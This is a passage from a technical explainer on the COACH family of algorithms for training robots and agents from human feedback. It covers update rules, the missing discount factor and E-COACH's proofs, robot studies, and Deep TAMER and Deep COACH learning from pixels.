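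Weak praise cannot make COACH unlearn an action in this way, but continued praise can make it forget what to do in another situation that shares some of the same features. Praise for staying with both objects in view raises the weights that link staying to pink and to orange. If the trainer kept praising, the robot would eventually stay when it saw the cylinder alone, although it should drive then. The demonstration ended after one press, too soon for this to appear.

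### Changing the preferences directly

On the TurtleBot, COACH used the direct rule, which moves the parameters along the gradient of the chosen action's preference. MacGlashan and colleagues took this rule from an early reinforcement-learning textbook by Sutton and Barto, where a critic supplies the number that raises or lowers the preference.

The direct rule is easy to compare with the policy gradient. For a softmax policy, the score of an action is the gradient of its preference minus the average preference gradient over all the actions. Multiplying by the feedback and averaging over the robot's choices in a state gives the average policy-gradient update:

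$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s) f(s,a) \nabla h(s,a)\; -\; \bar f(s) \sum_b \pi(b \mid s) \nabla h(s,b), \qquad \bar f(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) f(s,a)$$

The first sum is the average update of the direct rule. The second is zero for exact advantages. When the feedback does not average to zero, the direct rule adds $\bar f(s)$ times the average preference gradient to the update, which strengthens the robot's current habits if praise outweighs criticism and weakens them if criticism outweighs praise.

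Whether the push hurts depends on when in training it comes. In the earlier example, the robot could turn away, wait or drive forward, and it mostly turned away early in training and mostly drove forward later. The table shows the average change in its preferences for these three actions, in that order, under the direct rule. The policy-gradient rule would produce the first row regardless of the trainer.

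| Trainer | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Sends exact advantages | (−0.32, 0.06, 0.26) | (−0.14, −0.09, 0.23) |
| Adds one point to each signal | (0.48, 0.16, 0.36) | (−0.09, −0.04, 1.13) |
| Takes one point off each signal | (−1.12, −0.04, 0.16) | (−0.19, −0.14, −0.68) |

A generous trainer does harm early in training, by praising a bad habit, but not later, when the robot's habit is the right one. A strict trainer speeds up early learning by breaking the bad habit, but will unteach the right action if the strictness continues. Short of sending exact advantages, the best a trainer can do with the direct rule is to criticise at the start and ease off as the robot improves.

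In return, the direct rule makes a settled habit much easier to correct. Najar, Sigaud and Chetouani (2019) predicted in *Interactively shaping robot behaviour with unlabeled human instructions* that COACH's gradient would dampen feedback whenever an action's probability is close to 0 or 1, making the policy hard for a trainer to correct. They are right only about probabilities near 1. The score of the action taken shrinks as its probability grows, so feedback has nearly its full effect on a rare action when the agent takes it, but only a hundredth of its full effect on an action the agent takes 99% of the time.

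Suppose a robot has two actions and takes the wrong one 99% of the time. If the trainer presses −1 after each wrong action and the learning rate is 0.05, reaching an even split takes about 92 presses under the direct rule and about 1,030 under the policy gradient. But the objection does not apply to the TurtleBot, because its rule was in effect the one that Najar and colleagues preferred.

They tested their version in simulation. It adds a fixed multiple of the feedback, which is +1 or −1, to the preference for the last action. A simulated teacher praised every action that matched its own policy and criticised all others. The robot had to sort objects on a table in one task and find its way through a maze in the other. In 99% of 1,000 sessions, it learned to sort within 503 steps and learned the maze within 393. When it learned from the task's reward alone, it took up to about 25,000 steps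 to learn the maze in 99% of sessions, and in 716 of the 1,000 sorting sessions it never reached the shortest solution.

This teacher happens to suit the direct rule, which does well when feedback is strict early and generous late. A sorting robot that picks at random among eight actions, one of which is right, gets −1 seven times out of eight, so its average feedback starts at −0.75. By the end it gets +1 every time. The teacher produces this pattern without estimating any advantage. Other kinds of feedback, such as steady encouragement from a beginner, would be a harder test of the rule.

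### How far the robot results go

MacGlashan and colleagues call the robot results qualitative. They do not report how many sessions they ran, how many signals each took, whether any failed, or how closely the robot followed the ball at the end. The only trainer had helped design the algorithm. The study therefore shows that an expert can teach these behaviours quickly with COACH, but it did not test whether someone who knows nothing about traces would know when to press +4.

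Another weakness of the comparison with TAMER is that the trainer used COACH's teaching style. MacGlashan and colleagues note that TAMER does not support diminishing returns or policy shaping, so its forgetting on the TurtleBot shows how it performs when a trainer gradually reduces praise. It might have done better with a trainer who praised good actions equally strongly every time, although the trainer would have had to keep doing so for the whole session.

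An earlier robot study gives some idea of what TAMER can do with a trainer who knows it well. In *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, Knox, Stone and Breazeal used TAMER to teach a wheeled robot called Nexi to respond to an object that the trainer moved around. Nexi's only inputs were the object's distance and direction, and it could turn left, turn right, drive forward or stay. Knox trained it with a presentation remote that sent +1 or −1. Nexi learned five behaviours, including keeping a conversational distance from the object and turning away from it. Learning to drive to the object and stop took 27.3 minutes of active training, or 38.5 minutes in all.

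Nexi's 27.3-minute session looks slow next to COACH's two minutes, but the robots are hard to compare. Nexi's actions lasted 1.5 or 2.5 seconds, so it made only about 650 to 1,100 decisions in that time, whereas the TurtleBot made over 3,600 in two minutes. Nexi also aimed to drive at 7.5 centimetres per second and turn at 0.15 radians per second. At those speeds, a metre takes 13 seconds and a half-turn takes 21, so the trainer must have spent much of the session waiting for the robot to get somewhere.

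Knox and colleagues traced nearly all of their failed sessions to moments when what the trainer saw didn't match what the robot was acting on. The robot often started an action before the trainer could see it move. Even more often, the object left the range of the motion-tracking cameras, and the robot kept acting on its last known position while the trainer praised or scolded it based on what they could see. The researchers added an alarm that sounded whenever the cameras lost the object.

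The TurtleBot's trainer faced a similar risk, because they could see a ball just outside the camera frame that the robot could not. MacGlashan and colleagues list the trainer's inability to see what the robot perceives as one of the challenges they wanted COACH to meet. The five successes suggest that it could, in an uncluttered setting with two brightly coloured objects and features designed to find them.

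### Robots trained with similar methods

After their simulations, Najar and colleagues taught a Baxter, a two-armed robot, to sort objects on a table, with the first author nodding or shaking his head after each action. They replaced the direct update with Q-learning at $\gamma = 0$, arguing that the Q-values then play the same role as preferences. But each Q-value moves 30% of the way towards the latest signal, so the rule behaves like TAMER's, and weak praise can lower the value of a well-learned action.

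When the first author taught the robot with only nods and head shakes, sessions averaged 33 minutes with a simple description of the objects and 67 minutes with a detailed one. With the detailed description, the robot had still not fully learned the task after an hour. Each action took about 8.5 seconds, so the teacher could judge every action separately and did not need a delay or a trace. When the teacher could also point to show which action to take, and the robot learned on its own what the gestures meant, the averages fell to 25 and 31 minutes. Each average covers four sessions with the same teacher.

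Pérez-Dattari and colleagues also worked with physical robots, a small camera-guided vehicle called a Duckiebot and an arm with three joints. They used a different algorithm that is also called COACH, so their results do not further test the idea that human feedback estimates the advantage.

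## Does the original algorithm maximise discounted reward, and what does the episodic version repair?

Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans (COACH) does not in general maximise discounted reward, even if every signal from the trainer is a perfect advantage. Shah and colleagues, including Michael Littman, one of COACH's inventors, traced the problem to a factor that the algorithm leaves out.

The discount factor $\gamma$ does two jobs in the policy gradient theorem. It shrinks later rewards when an action's value is calculated, and a COACH trainer takes care of this by judging how much the future matters. It also shrinks the weight of later decisions. The update for the action at step $t$ should be multiplied by $\gamma^t$, because an improvement late in an episode adds less to the return from the start. Nothing in COACH does this. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a decision at step 10 should count for 35%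 as much as one at step 0, but COACH weights them equally. With exact advantages, the average changes over an episode, before the learning rate, are

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t A^\pi(s_t,a_t)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]}_{\text{COACH}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t A^\pi(s_t,a_t)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]}_{\text{policy gradient}}$$

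Shah and colleagues put the factor back in a variant called Episodic COACH (E-COACH). They set out to prove that it converges under three kinds of feedback: the task's one-step reward, a signal that is 1 if the action matches the trainer's target policy and 0 otherwise, and the advantage.

### How much harm the omission can do

Leaving out $\gamma^t$ is common in ordinary reinforcement learning too. In *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, Nota and Thomas (2019) examined the eight policy-gradient algorithms in Stable Baselines, a popular library, and found that none of them explicitly includes the factor. Only one of the eight papers that introduced these algorithms pointed this out. Nota and Thomas then asked whether the update without $\gamma^t$ might be the gradient of some other quantity, which the algorithm would then be maximising instead.

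They answered with a task of at most two steps. In the first state, the agent continues with probability $x$ or stops. If it continues, it receives a reward of 1 with probability $y$ and otherwise gets nothing. The probabilities $x$ and $y$ depend on separate parameters, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$. The discounted return is $\gamma x y$, so its derivatives with respect to $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are $\gamma x' y$ and $\gamma x y'$, where primes denote derivatives of each probability with respect to its own parameter. Without the factor $\gamma^t$ in the update, the second term becomes $x y'$, because that decision comes at step $t = 1$, where the factor equals $\gamma$.

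If some function had slope $\gamma x' y$ in $\theta_1$ and slope $x y'$ in $\theta_2$, differentiating the first by $\theta_2$ and the second by $\theta_1$ would give the same result, because the order of differentiation does not matter. But the results are $\gamma x' y'$ and $x' y'$, which differ whenever $\gamma$ is below 1, so no such function exists.

In this task the omission is harmless. Both slopes are still positive, and the agent still learns to go on and collect the reward. But Nota and Thomas also found a task where the same omission leads to the worst possible policy. The agent has a single parameter, so it chooses action 1 with the same probability $p$ in every state. It makes two decisions that matter, and the second also fixes a later reward:

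| | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the first decision | +1 | −1 |
| Reward for the second decision | −2 | +2 |
| Later reward, set by the second decision | +100 | −100 |

Take $\gamma = 0$, so that only the first reward counts. The discounted return is then $2p - 1$, so always choosing action 1 is best. It is also best without discounting, with a return of 99. The first decision pushes $p$ up by $2p(1-p)$ and the second pushes it down by $4p(1-p)$. The policy gradient gives the second decision a weight of $\gamma^1 = 0$, so $p$ rises. An update that weights both decisions equally pushes $p$ down by $2p(1-p)$, and the agent ends up always choosing action 2. Its return is then −1 with discounting and −99 without, the lowest possible in both cases.

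This is what COACH would do on average with a trainer who sent exact advantages at $\gamma = 0$. A trainer who cares only about the next reward is an extreme case, but Nota and Thomas say that similar examples exist at $\gamma = 0.99$ or higher if the task is long enough. The example also requires the agent to use the same parameter in different states. They note that this happens whenever an agent uses an approximating function such as a neural network, or cannot tell some states apart, as was true of the TurtleBot.

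Shah and colleagues are inconsistent about advantage feedback. They say in their abstract that COACH can behave suboptimally under all three kinds of feedback, but later write that it "should converge" under advantage feedback, citing MacGlashan and colleagues' argument. That argument assumes that the agent visits states in the discounted proportions, and Shah and colleagues' main complaint is that COACH does not make its updates in those proportions. The two statements are compatible only if "converge" means that the policy stops changing, whether or not it is optimal. In Nota and Thomas's example, the policy converges in this sense to the worst possible policy.

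### When the omission does little harm

Shah and colleagues' expectation is better supported when the agent has separate preferences for each state. For that case, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) proved in *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch* that the update without $\gamma^t$ still reaches the optimal discounted return, assuming that the agent follows the exact average update and may start in any state. With separate preferences, giving a state too much weight only makes the agent learn faster there, whereas it changes the trade-off between two states that share a parameter.

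Leaving out the factor changes the speed of learning, though not always for the worse. If every state has a single best action, whether the agent closes the remaining gap faster or slower depends on how often the optimal policy visits each state, with and without discounting. In the worst case, the agent rarely visits some states that matter a lot in the discounted return.

For agents with shared parameters, the omission matters less the further ahead the trainer looks. Nota (2022) showed in *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* that the shortened update differs from the gradient of the undiscounted return by at most a constant times $1 - \gamma$. If $\gamma$ rises towards 1 as the learning rate shrinks, so that $1 - \gamma$ is never more than a fixed multiple of the learning rate, the agent has the usual guarantee for the undiscounted return. In COACH, $\gamma$ exists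 only in the trainer's judgement, so the trainer would have to look further ahead as training continued. The constant can also be very large, since it grows with the number of states and the length of the task.

So a far-sighted trainer who sends advantages is, roughly, training a COACH agent to maximise total reward. Many trainers may want this. Someone teaching a robot to fetch a ball probably doesn't want it to care less about its tenth move than its first. Nota and Thomas point out that the discounted return corresponds to few real tasks, and that Sutton and Barto, whose textbook is standard in the field, have argued for dropping it.

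A trainer who wants to maximise the discounted return can restore the missing factor of $\gamma^t$ without changing the algorithm, by ending each run with probability $1 - \gamma$ after every step and returning the agent to the start. This multiplies the probability of reaching step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, so the agent visits states in the proportions the discounted return requires. The trainer must still judge each action as if the run would continue. At $\gamma = 0.99$, an average run would last 100 steps, or about 3.3 seconds on the TurtleBot.

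### Five states in a row

Shah and colleagues show how discounting can change the best decision using a row of five states with the agent in the middle. The first step left gives a reward of 4 and the second gives 10. The first step right gives 10, and there is no reward after it. Going left is worth $4 + 10\gamma$ and going right is worth 10, so left is better when $\gamma$ is above 0.6.

They claim that COACH ignores the discount factor and behaves as if $\gamma$ were 1. If that were right, an agent trained with reward feedback would go left even when $\gamma$ is 0.3 and going right is better. But under reward feedback the trace decay $\lambda$ acts as COACH's own discount, so the first decision gets the following credit:

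| Trace decay $\lambda$ | Credit for left | Credit for right | COACH learns to go |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 10 | right |
| 0.5 | 9 | 10 | right |
| 0.9 | 13 | 10 | left |
| 1 | 14 | 10 | left |

For this decision, COACH behaves as if $\gamma$ were equal to $\lambda$, so the claim is true only at $\lambda = 1$. The basic version, with $\lambda = 0$, makes the opposite mistake and goes right even at $\gamma = 0.99$, when going left is worth 13.9. If the designer sets $\lambda$ equal to $\gamma$, COACH makes the correct choice at every discount factor.

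The example doesn't test the missing $\gamma^t$, since the only real decision comes at step 0, where $\gamma^0 = 1$. The trainer's choice of feedback matters more. With exact advantages, the feedback for going left is $(1-p)(10\gamma - 6)$, where $p$ is the current probability of going left. This is positive exactly when $\gamma$ is above 0.6, so COACH learns the better action for any $\lambda$.

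Shah and colleagues also write that COACH will converge under reward feedback, though to a suboptimal policy. They have good grounds for this when $\lambda = 1$ and the task ends, because the average update is then the gradient of the undiscounted return. When $\lambda < 1$, the average update is the kind Nota and Thomas studied, with $\lambda$ in place of $\gamma$, and may not be the gradient of any function. The agent may still converge, but the usual proof does not apply.

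### How E-COACH works

E-COACH starts with all its parameters at zero and divides training into episodes. At the beginning of each episode it clears its eligibility trace $e$ and sets its step counter $t$ to 0. At each step:

1. The agent draws an action $a_t$ from its policy.
2. It observes the next state and the trainer's feedback $f_{t+1}$.
3. It adds the score of the action to the trace without shrinking what is already there: $e \leftarrow e + \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$.
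4. It changes the policy: $\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, \gamma^t f_{t+1}\, e$.

The trace works like a COACH trace with $\lambda = 1$, so every action in the episode keeps its full weight until the episode ends. The agent discounts in the last line, where it shrinks the feedback according to how late it comes. It therefore needs a value of $\gamma$, which COACH does not, and a clock that restarts with each episode. E-COACH does not shift feedback back in time to allow for human reaction time.

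### The proof for reward feedback

Suppose that the trainer sends the task's one-step reward, so that $f_{t+1} = r_{t+1}$, and that the episode's last action comes at step $L$. Suppose also that the policy stays fixed during the episode. Adding up all the changes gives

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha \sum_{\tau=0}^{L} \gamma^\tau r_{\tau+1} \sum_{t=0}^{\tau} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

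The inner sum is the trace at step $\tau$. Grouping the terms by action instead of by reward, as with COACH's own trace, gives

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha \sum_{t=0}^{L} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \sum_{\tau=t}^{L} \gamma^\tau r_{\tau+1}$$

Every term in the inner sum contains at least $\gamma^t$. Taking that factor out leaves the return from step $t$:

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha \sum_{t=0}^{L} \gamma^t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \left( r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots \right)$$

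The bracketed term is $G_t$, whose average for a given state and action is $Q^\pi(s_t, a_t)$. The average change is therefore the learning rate times the policy gradient, including the $\gamma^t$ that COACH lacks. Multiplying the feedback by $\gamma^\tau$ is enough because $\gamma^\tau = \gamma^t \gamma^{\tau - t}$, where $\gamma^t$ weights the decision and $\gamma^{\tau - t}$ discounts the reward as seen from that decision.

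For example, if a three-step episode ends with a reward of 5 and $\gamma = 0.9$, E-COACH credits each action with $0.81 \times 5 = 4.05$. Later actions are discounted less because they are closer to the reward, but more because they come later in the episode, and the two effects cancel exactly. COACH with $\lambda = 0.9$ would credit the actions with 4.05, 4.5 and 5, weighting the later ones too heavily.

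Shah and colleagues observe that E-COACH makes the same average update as REINFORCE, an older policy-gradient algorithm that waits until the episode ends and then calculates the return from every step. E-COACH builds up the same total during the episode, which suits a trainer who wants to see the effect of each signal.

The proof requires the policy to stay fixed during an episode, though Shah and colleagues do not state this assumption. E-COACH changes $\theta$ after every signal, so the later scores in the trace come from a slightly different policy than the earlier ones. A small learning rate keeps the error small. The agent could instead apply all its changes at the end of the episode, but then the trainer would no longer see it respond immediately.

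Reward feedback is convenient for a proof, and the trainer does not have to consider future rewards when giving it. However, Shah and colleagues acknowledge, citing Ho and colleagues, that people do not typically teach this way.

### The proof for advantage feedback

Now let $f_{t+1} = A^\pi(s_t, a_t)$. Collecting the terms by action works just as before and gives

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha \sum_{t=0}^{L} \gamma^t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \sum_{k=0}^{L-t} \gamma^k A^\pi(s_{t+k}, a_{t+k})$$

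The advantages of later actions average to zero whatever $a_t$ was, just as they do with COACH's trace, so only the term with $k = 0$ is left:

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta\theta] = \alpha \sum_{t=0}^{L} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, A^\pi(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

This is the same policy gradient as before, since subtracting $V^\pi$ from $Q^\pi$ does not change the average.

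If the trainer responds at once, the trace therefore only adds noise. The only part of E-COACH that repairs anything for advantage feedback is $\gamma^t$. In the earlier example of an invented robot that chooses evenly between two actions, a press aimed at the right action moves a preference by 0.5 before the learning rate. After 100 steps with a trace that never fades, the other 99 scores add noise with a standard deviation of about 5, compared with about 1.6 for COACH's trace with $\lambda = 0.95$.

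The trace is useful if the trainer reacts late. A judged action is still in the trace at full weight when the press arrives, so the agent needs no delay setting, and the feedback loses weight only through the extra discounting. A press that comes 15 steps late at $\gamma = 0.99$ keeps 86% of its weight. Praise for an episode's last few actions may come too late to count, though, because the trace is cleared when the next episode begins.

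The factor $\gamma^t$ also has a drawback, because it weakens feedback given late in an episode. On a robot that acts every 33 milliseconds, $\gamma = 0.99$ reduces the effect of a button press to about 5% after ten seconds and to practically nothing after a minute. If the robot first sees the ball a minute into the episode, the trainer cannot teach it what to do there. E-COACH therefore suits short episodes or a $\gamma$ very close to 1. None of the five TurtleBot behaviours needed an episode, and the trainer could correct any of them at any time.

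Restoring the factor can also make learning worse. According to Wang and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues added it to the widely used policy-gradient algorithm PPO and found that PPO without it did better on some tasks. Zhang and colleagues suggested that a neural network learns useful features from late steps even if these steps hardly affect the discounted return. Nota and Thomas consider it an open question why algorithms without the factor work as well as they do.

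### The proof for policy feedback

With policy feedback, the trainer has a target policy in mind and sends 1 if the action matches it and 0 if it does not. Shah and colleagues treat this signal as the reward in a second task with the same states and actions as the real one. They argue in two stages that E-COACH will learn the target policy.

They prove in Theorem 2 that if every optimal policy in the second task is also optimal in the real one, a policy that is close to optimal in the second task is close to optimal in the real one. The proof considers an agent that follows the optimal policy for the first $n$ steps and the learned policy after that. Switching one step earlier loses at most $\gamma^n$ times the difference between the two policies' action probabilities at that step, times a bound $W$ on the value of any action. Adding up these losses over all $n$ gives a total loss of at most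 $W\delta$, where $\delta$ measures how much the two policies differ in the states that the optimal policy visits.

Theorem 2 assumes that E-COACH ends up close to the optimum, with a small $\delta$, but the proof for reward feedback doesn't guarantee this. That proof shows that E-COACH follows the policy gradient, and Shah and colleagues conclude from it only that the algorithm reaches a local optimum or a saddle point. A local optimum can be much worse than the best policy, as with the robot at the two identical junctions, which learned to go right for 6 when going left was worth 10.

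The bound also contains a small mistake. Shah and colleagues define $W$ by the highest and lowest values of the starting state, but an action later in the episode can be worth more than that. If the only reward is 100 steps away and $\gamma = 0.99$, the reward is worth 37% of its full value at the start. A policy that occasionally goes wrong at the last step can lose over a third more than $W\delta$. Defining $W$ as the largest action value in any state fixes this.

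In Theorem 3, Shah and colleagues try to show that the two tasks have the same optimal policy. An agent that always matches the target gets a signal of 1 at every step, for a total of

$$1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}$$

Any mismatch replaces one of these terms with zero, so no other policy can do as well. The argument works for a task that never ends, such as following a ball around a room, but fails for a task that ends at a goal, because the praise ends there too.

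### A loop that beats the goal

A task with two states is enough to show the problem. From state A, the target policy moves to state B, and from B it moves to the goal, which ends the episode. An agent that does this gets two signals of 1, worth $1 + \gamma$. But it could also go from A to B, step back to A, and repeat. It would then get 1 for every move to B and 0 for every move back:

$$1 + 0 + \gamma^2 + 0 + \gamma^4 + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - \gamma^2}$$

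At $\gamma = 0.99$, the loop is worth about 50 and reaching the goal is worth 1.99. The loop is better whenever $\gamma + \gamma^2 > 1$, or above about $\gamma = 0.62$. The best policy under the feedback is then not the target policy, so the condition for Theorem 2 does not hold. The loop is one of Knox and Stone's positive circuits, and it arises even though the trainer makes no mistakes and never praises a wrong move.

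E-COACH would fall into this loop from the start of training. Suppose the wrong action in A leaves the agent where it is, with no praise. With all parameters at zero, the agent chooses evenly between the two actions in each state. At $\gamma = 0.99$, state A is then worth about 2.9. In state B, going back to A is worth about 2.85 and reaching the goal is worth 1, so on average the first episode already teaches the agent to turn back, and the value of the loop rises as the agent turns back more often.

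Basic COACH, with $\lambda = 0$ and no discount factor, learns the task. It credits each signal only to the action that earned it, so the agent learns to go to B when in A and to the goal when in B. This runs against the claim by Shah and colleagues that COACH converges to a poor policy under policy feedback because it ignores the discount factor. The version with the discount factor and the long trace fails in this task because it accumulates a comment on one action as if it were a reward. COACH would have the same problem with a $\lambda$ above about 0.62.

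The trainer can prevent the loop by sending 0 for a match and −1 for a mismatch. The target policy then has a total of zero and every policy that deviates from it has a lower total, whether or not the task ends. The basic COACH update is the same on average with either scale, because the two differ by a constant. The constant matters with E-COACH, because it is added more times for a policy that takes longer to finish.

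### The grid experiment

Shah and colleagues compared E-COACH with Q-learning and TAMER on a simulated 10-by-10 grid. They ran each algorithm ten times with each of three kinds of feedback, for 150 episodes of at most 1,000 steps, and plotted the average reward. They report that E-COACH and Q-learning maximised reward with all three. TAMER did badly with reward feedback, as expected of an algorithm that uses only the next signal, and struggled with advantage feedback.

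The comparison leaves out the original COACH, so it gives no evidence that the repaired algorithm learns better than the original. A program supplied all the feedback and always followed one of the three rules exactly.

The result for policy feedback is surprising, because MacGlashan and colleagues had found that Q-learning failed with very similar feedback on their own grid. They explained that Q-learning "tries to avoid ending the trial". E-COACH under policy feedback maximises the same discounted sum of signals, so it should have the same incentive. If the agent had to cross the ten-by-ten grid from corner to corner, the 18 correct moves would give a discounted sum of 16.5 at $\gamma = 0.99$, far less than the 50 from stepping back and forth between two squares.

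Several differences between the experiments could explain this. Shah and colleagues do not report the discount factor, and a low enough one would make going to the goal the better policy. They do not say whether reaching the goal ended the episode or the agent could stay there and collect more praise, as their proof requires. They also do not say whether the plotted reward was the task's reward or the feedback. If it was the feedback, an agent going back and forth for 1,000 steps would appear very successful.

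The two studies also disagree about advantage feedback. Q-learning seemed to converge on Shah and colleagues' grid but mostly did poorly in MacGlashan and colleagues' 2017 experiments. Shah and colleagues suggest that carefully lowering its learning rate might help, since the policy and the feedback keep changing each other. They also cite the 2017 experiments as showing that TAMER did well with advantages, although many of its runs there failed. MacGlashan and colleagues plotted the number of steps to the goal, so an agent that loops scores badly. Plotting the same measure for E-COACH under policy feedback would show whether it reaches the goal or has learned to avoid it.

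## What had to change to train neural networks from pixels?

On the TurtleBot, the designers chose image features that picked out one pink object and one orange one, so the trainer's signals only had to set the weights on a few dozen numbers. Most tasks come without such features. Deep COACH, which Dilip Arumugam, Jun Ki Lee, Sophie Saskin and Michael Littman introduced in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, works from the raw picture of the computer game Minecraft. A neural network takes in 84 × 84 pixels in three colours, or 21,168 numbers, and gives a probability for each action.

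Networks that process images often have hundreds of thousands of parameters and learn them from millions of examples. A person training an agent for 15 minutes gives perhaps a hundred feedback signals. Most of the changes in Deep COACH are meant to let the network learn from so little feedback, and the rest keep the agent's behaviour easy for the trainer to interpret.

(The name has a second owner. *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics based on Simulations* (2022) uses "Deep COACH" for the neural-network version of COrrective Advice Communicated by Humans, the unrelated algorithm with the same acronym.)

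### Deep TAMER

TAMER's developers had faced the same problem two years earlier. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) taught an agent to play the Atari game Bowling from its screen. About 20 times a second, the agent chose to move up, move down, bowl or do nothing, based on the two latest greyscale images, which together contained 51,200 numbers.

Warnell and colleagues reduced how much had to be learned from human feedback by training part of the system beforehand. An agent playing at random collected images. One network, the encoder, compressed each pair of images into 100 numbers, and a second network tried to reconstruct the images from those numbers. The reconstruction errors trained both networks, so nobody had to label anything. Warnell and colleagues then discarded the second network and froze the encoder. This left 76,035 fewer parameters to learn from the trainer's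 feedback, which only had to train a small network of about 2,000 parameters to predict the feedback for each action.

The agent also used every signal many times. It stored each one with the recent actions the trainer might have been responding to, and every ten steps it learned from a random sample of the stored signals. It also learned from each new signal immediately, so that the trainer could see an effect.

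Nine people each trained an agent for 15 minutes after a 10-minute practice session. Every agent ended up at least as good as its trainer, and six were better. On average the agents passed their trainers' scores after seven minutes. The original TAMER, which predicts feedback with a weighted sum, learned nothing useful from the same images.

Deep TAMER spread credit for each feedback signal over everything that happened between 0.2 and 4 seconds earlier. A distribution that put most of the credit on the last second or so did worse, probably because trainers waited two to four seconds to see how many bowling pins fell before responding.

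Deep TAMER still predicts feedback from the state and action alone, so it keeps TAMER's assumption that the trainer's standard never changes. Deep COACH takes the frozen encoder and stored feedback from Deep TAMER and uses them to train a policy.

### The algorithm

Training begins with an encoder that has already learned from 10,000 images, which an agent acting at random collected in the same Minecraft room. After that, every step goes as follows:

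1. The agent takes the action to which its policy gives the highest probability, and records that probability as $p$.
2. It collects the trainer's feedback, which is −1, 0 or 1. It pairs this with the state, action and $p$ from one step earlier ($d = 1$) and adds the result to a list called a window.
3. If the feedback is not zero, the agent cuts the window to its latest 10 entries, stores it in a buffer and starts an empty one.
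4. It draws 16 stored windows at random. For each, it builds an eligibility trace from the oldest entry to the newest, $e \leftarrow \lambda e + \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{p} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, and multiplies the finished trace by the signal that closed the window.
5. It averages the 16 results, adds $\beta\, \nabla_\theta H(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_t))$, and moves $\theta$ in that direction.

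$H$ in the last line is the entropy of the policy, $-\sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \log \pi(a \mid s)$. It is largest when all actions are equally likely and zero when one action is certain.

### The encoder

Deep COACH's encoder has about 900,000 parameters, judging by its layers. The part that learns from the trainer has two layers of at most 30 units each, or roughly 3,000 to 4,000 parameters. As further reasons for keeping the encoder fixed, Arumugam and colleagues say that it can serve other tasks in the same world and that a run of bad feedback cannot damage it.

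A drawback is that the trainer's feedback doesn't affect what the encoder keeps, because the encoder learns whatever helps it reconstruct the image. A gold block on the far side of a room might cover 4 × 4 pixels, 0.2% of the image, and the encoder could drop it and still reconstruct the image almost as well. Praise could not then teach the agent to walk to the block, because two views that differ only in the block would give the same input to the part of the network that learns from feedback. The agents in these experiments did find the block, so the encoder kept enough information about it. A task that depended on a smaller object would be a harder test of the method.

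### Windows that end in a signal

Real-time COACH keeps one running trace for the whole session. Deep COACH splits that record into pieces, each ending with a button press, so that it can store and reuse them. A press therefore applies only to actions taken since the previous press. With Real-time COACH on the robot, a trainer could give an action more credit by pressing three times quickly instead of once. This doesn't work in Deep COACH, because the first press ends the piece and a second press on the next step applies only to the action after the one the trainer meant.

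The limit of ten steps hardly matters. With $\lambda = 0.35$, each action has 0.35 times the weight of the one after it, so the last action in a window gets 65% of the credit and the last three get 96%. The tenth-to-last action has only 0.00008 times the weight of the last. Arumugam and colleagues worry that a window may include behaviour the trainer did not mean to judge, but at this setting only the last few actions get much credit.

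It is less clear how much time two or three steps cover, because Arumugam and colleagues give two lengths for a step. When explaining the delay, they describe a step as "just over 1s", but in a footnote they write that they slowed the game's clock from 50 to 250 milliseconds per tick, which they equate with four actions per second. The session length fits the longer figure, since 500 steps in 10 to 15 minutes comes to between 1.2 and 1.8 seconds a step, while 500 steps of 250 milliseconds would last only about two minutes. Possibly each action lasted several ticks. A signal reaches back two to four seconds on the longer figure but less than a second on the shorter one, which would also put a one-step delay at the fast end of human reaction times.

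### Reusing old signals

The agent learns from 16 windows on every step, even when the trainer gives no feedback. Over 500 steps, it uses fewer than 100 feedback signals a total of 8,000 times, or more than 80 times each on average.

The difficulty is that a stored action came from an older policy. The ratio $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)/p$ in the fourth line, which Arumugam and colleagues took from earlier work on learning from another policy's behaviour, corrects for this. Suppose that the agent used to take an action 10% of the time and now takes it 50% of the time. The store contains that action a fifth as often as it would if the current policy had filled it, so each example counts five times. In general, if the old policy $b$ chose the actions,

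$$\sum_a b(a \mid s)\, \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{b(a \mid s)}\, f(s,a)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, f(s,a)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

and the right-hand side is the average update that the current policy would have produced. This also mends a fault in Real-time COACH, which calculates the scores of old actions with new parameters, so that they no longer average to zero. With the ratio, they do.

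The correction covers one action at a time. An older policy also reached different states, and the ratio leaves that alone.

### A policy that stays undecided

The remaining two changes concern what the trainer sees. Arumugam and colleagues expected trainers to get frustrated and give up if they pressed the button and saw nothing happen. A policy that has settled on one action reacts slowly to feedback, because the score of an action shrinks as its probability approaches 1.

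The entropy term keeps the policy from becoming nearly certain of one action by pushing it back towards equal probabilities on every step, with a high coefficient of $\beta = 1.5$. For example, with a learning rate of 0.05 and a separate preference for each of three actions, if the probabilities are 36%, 33% and 31%, two presses of −1 on the first action make the second the most likely. If they are 99%, 0.5% and 0.5%, it takes about 1,400 presses before the first action is no longer the most likely.

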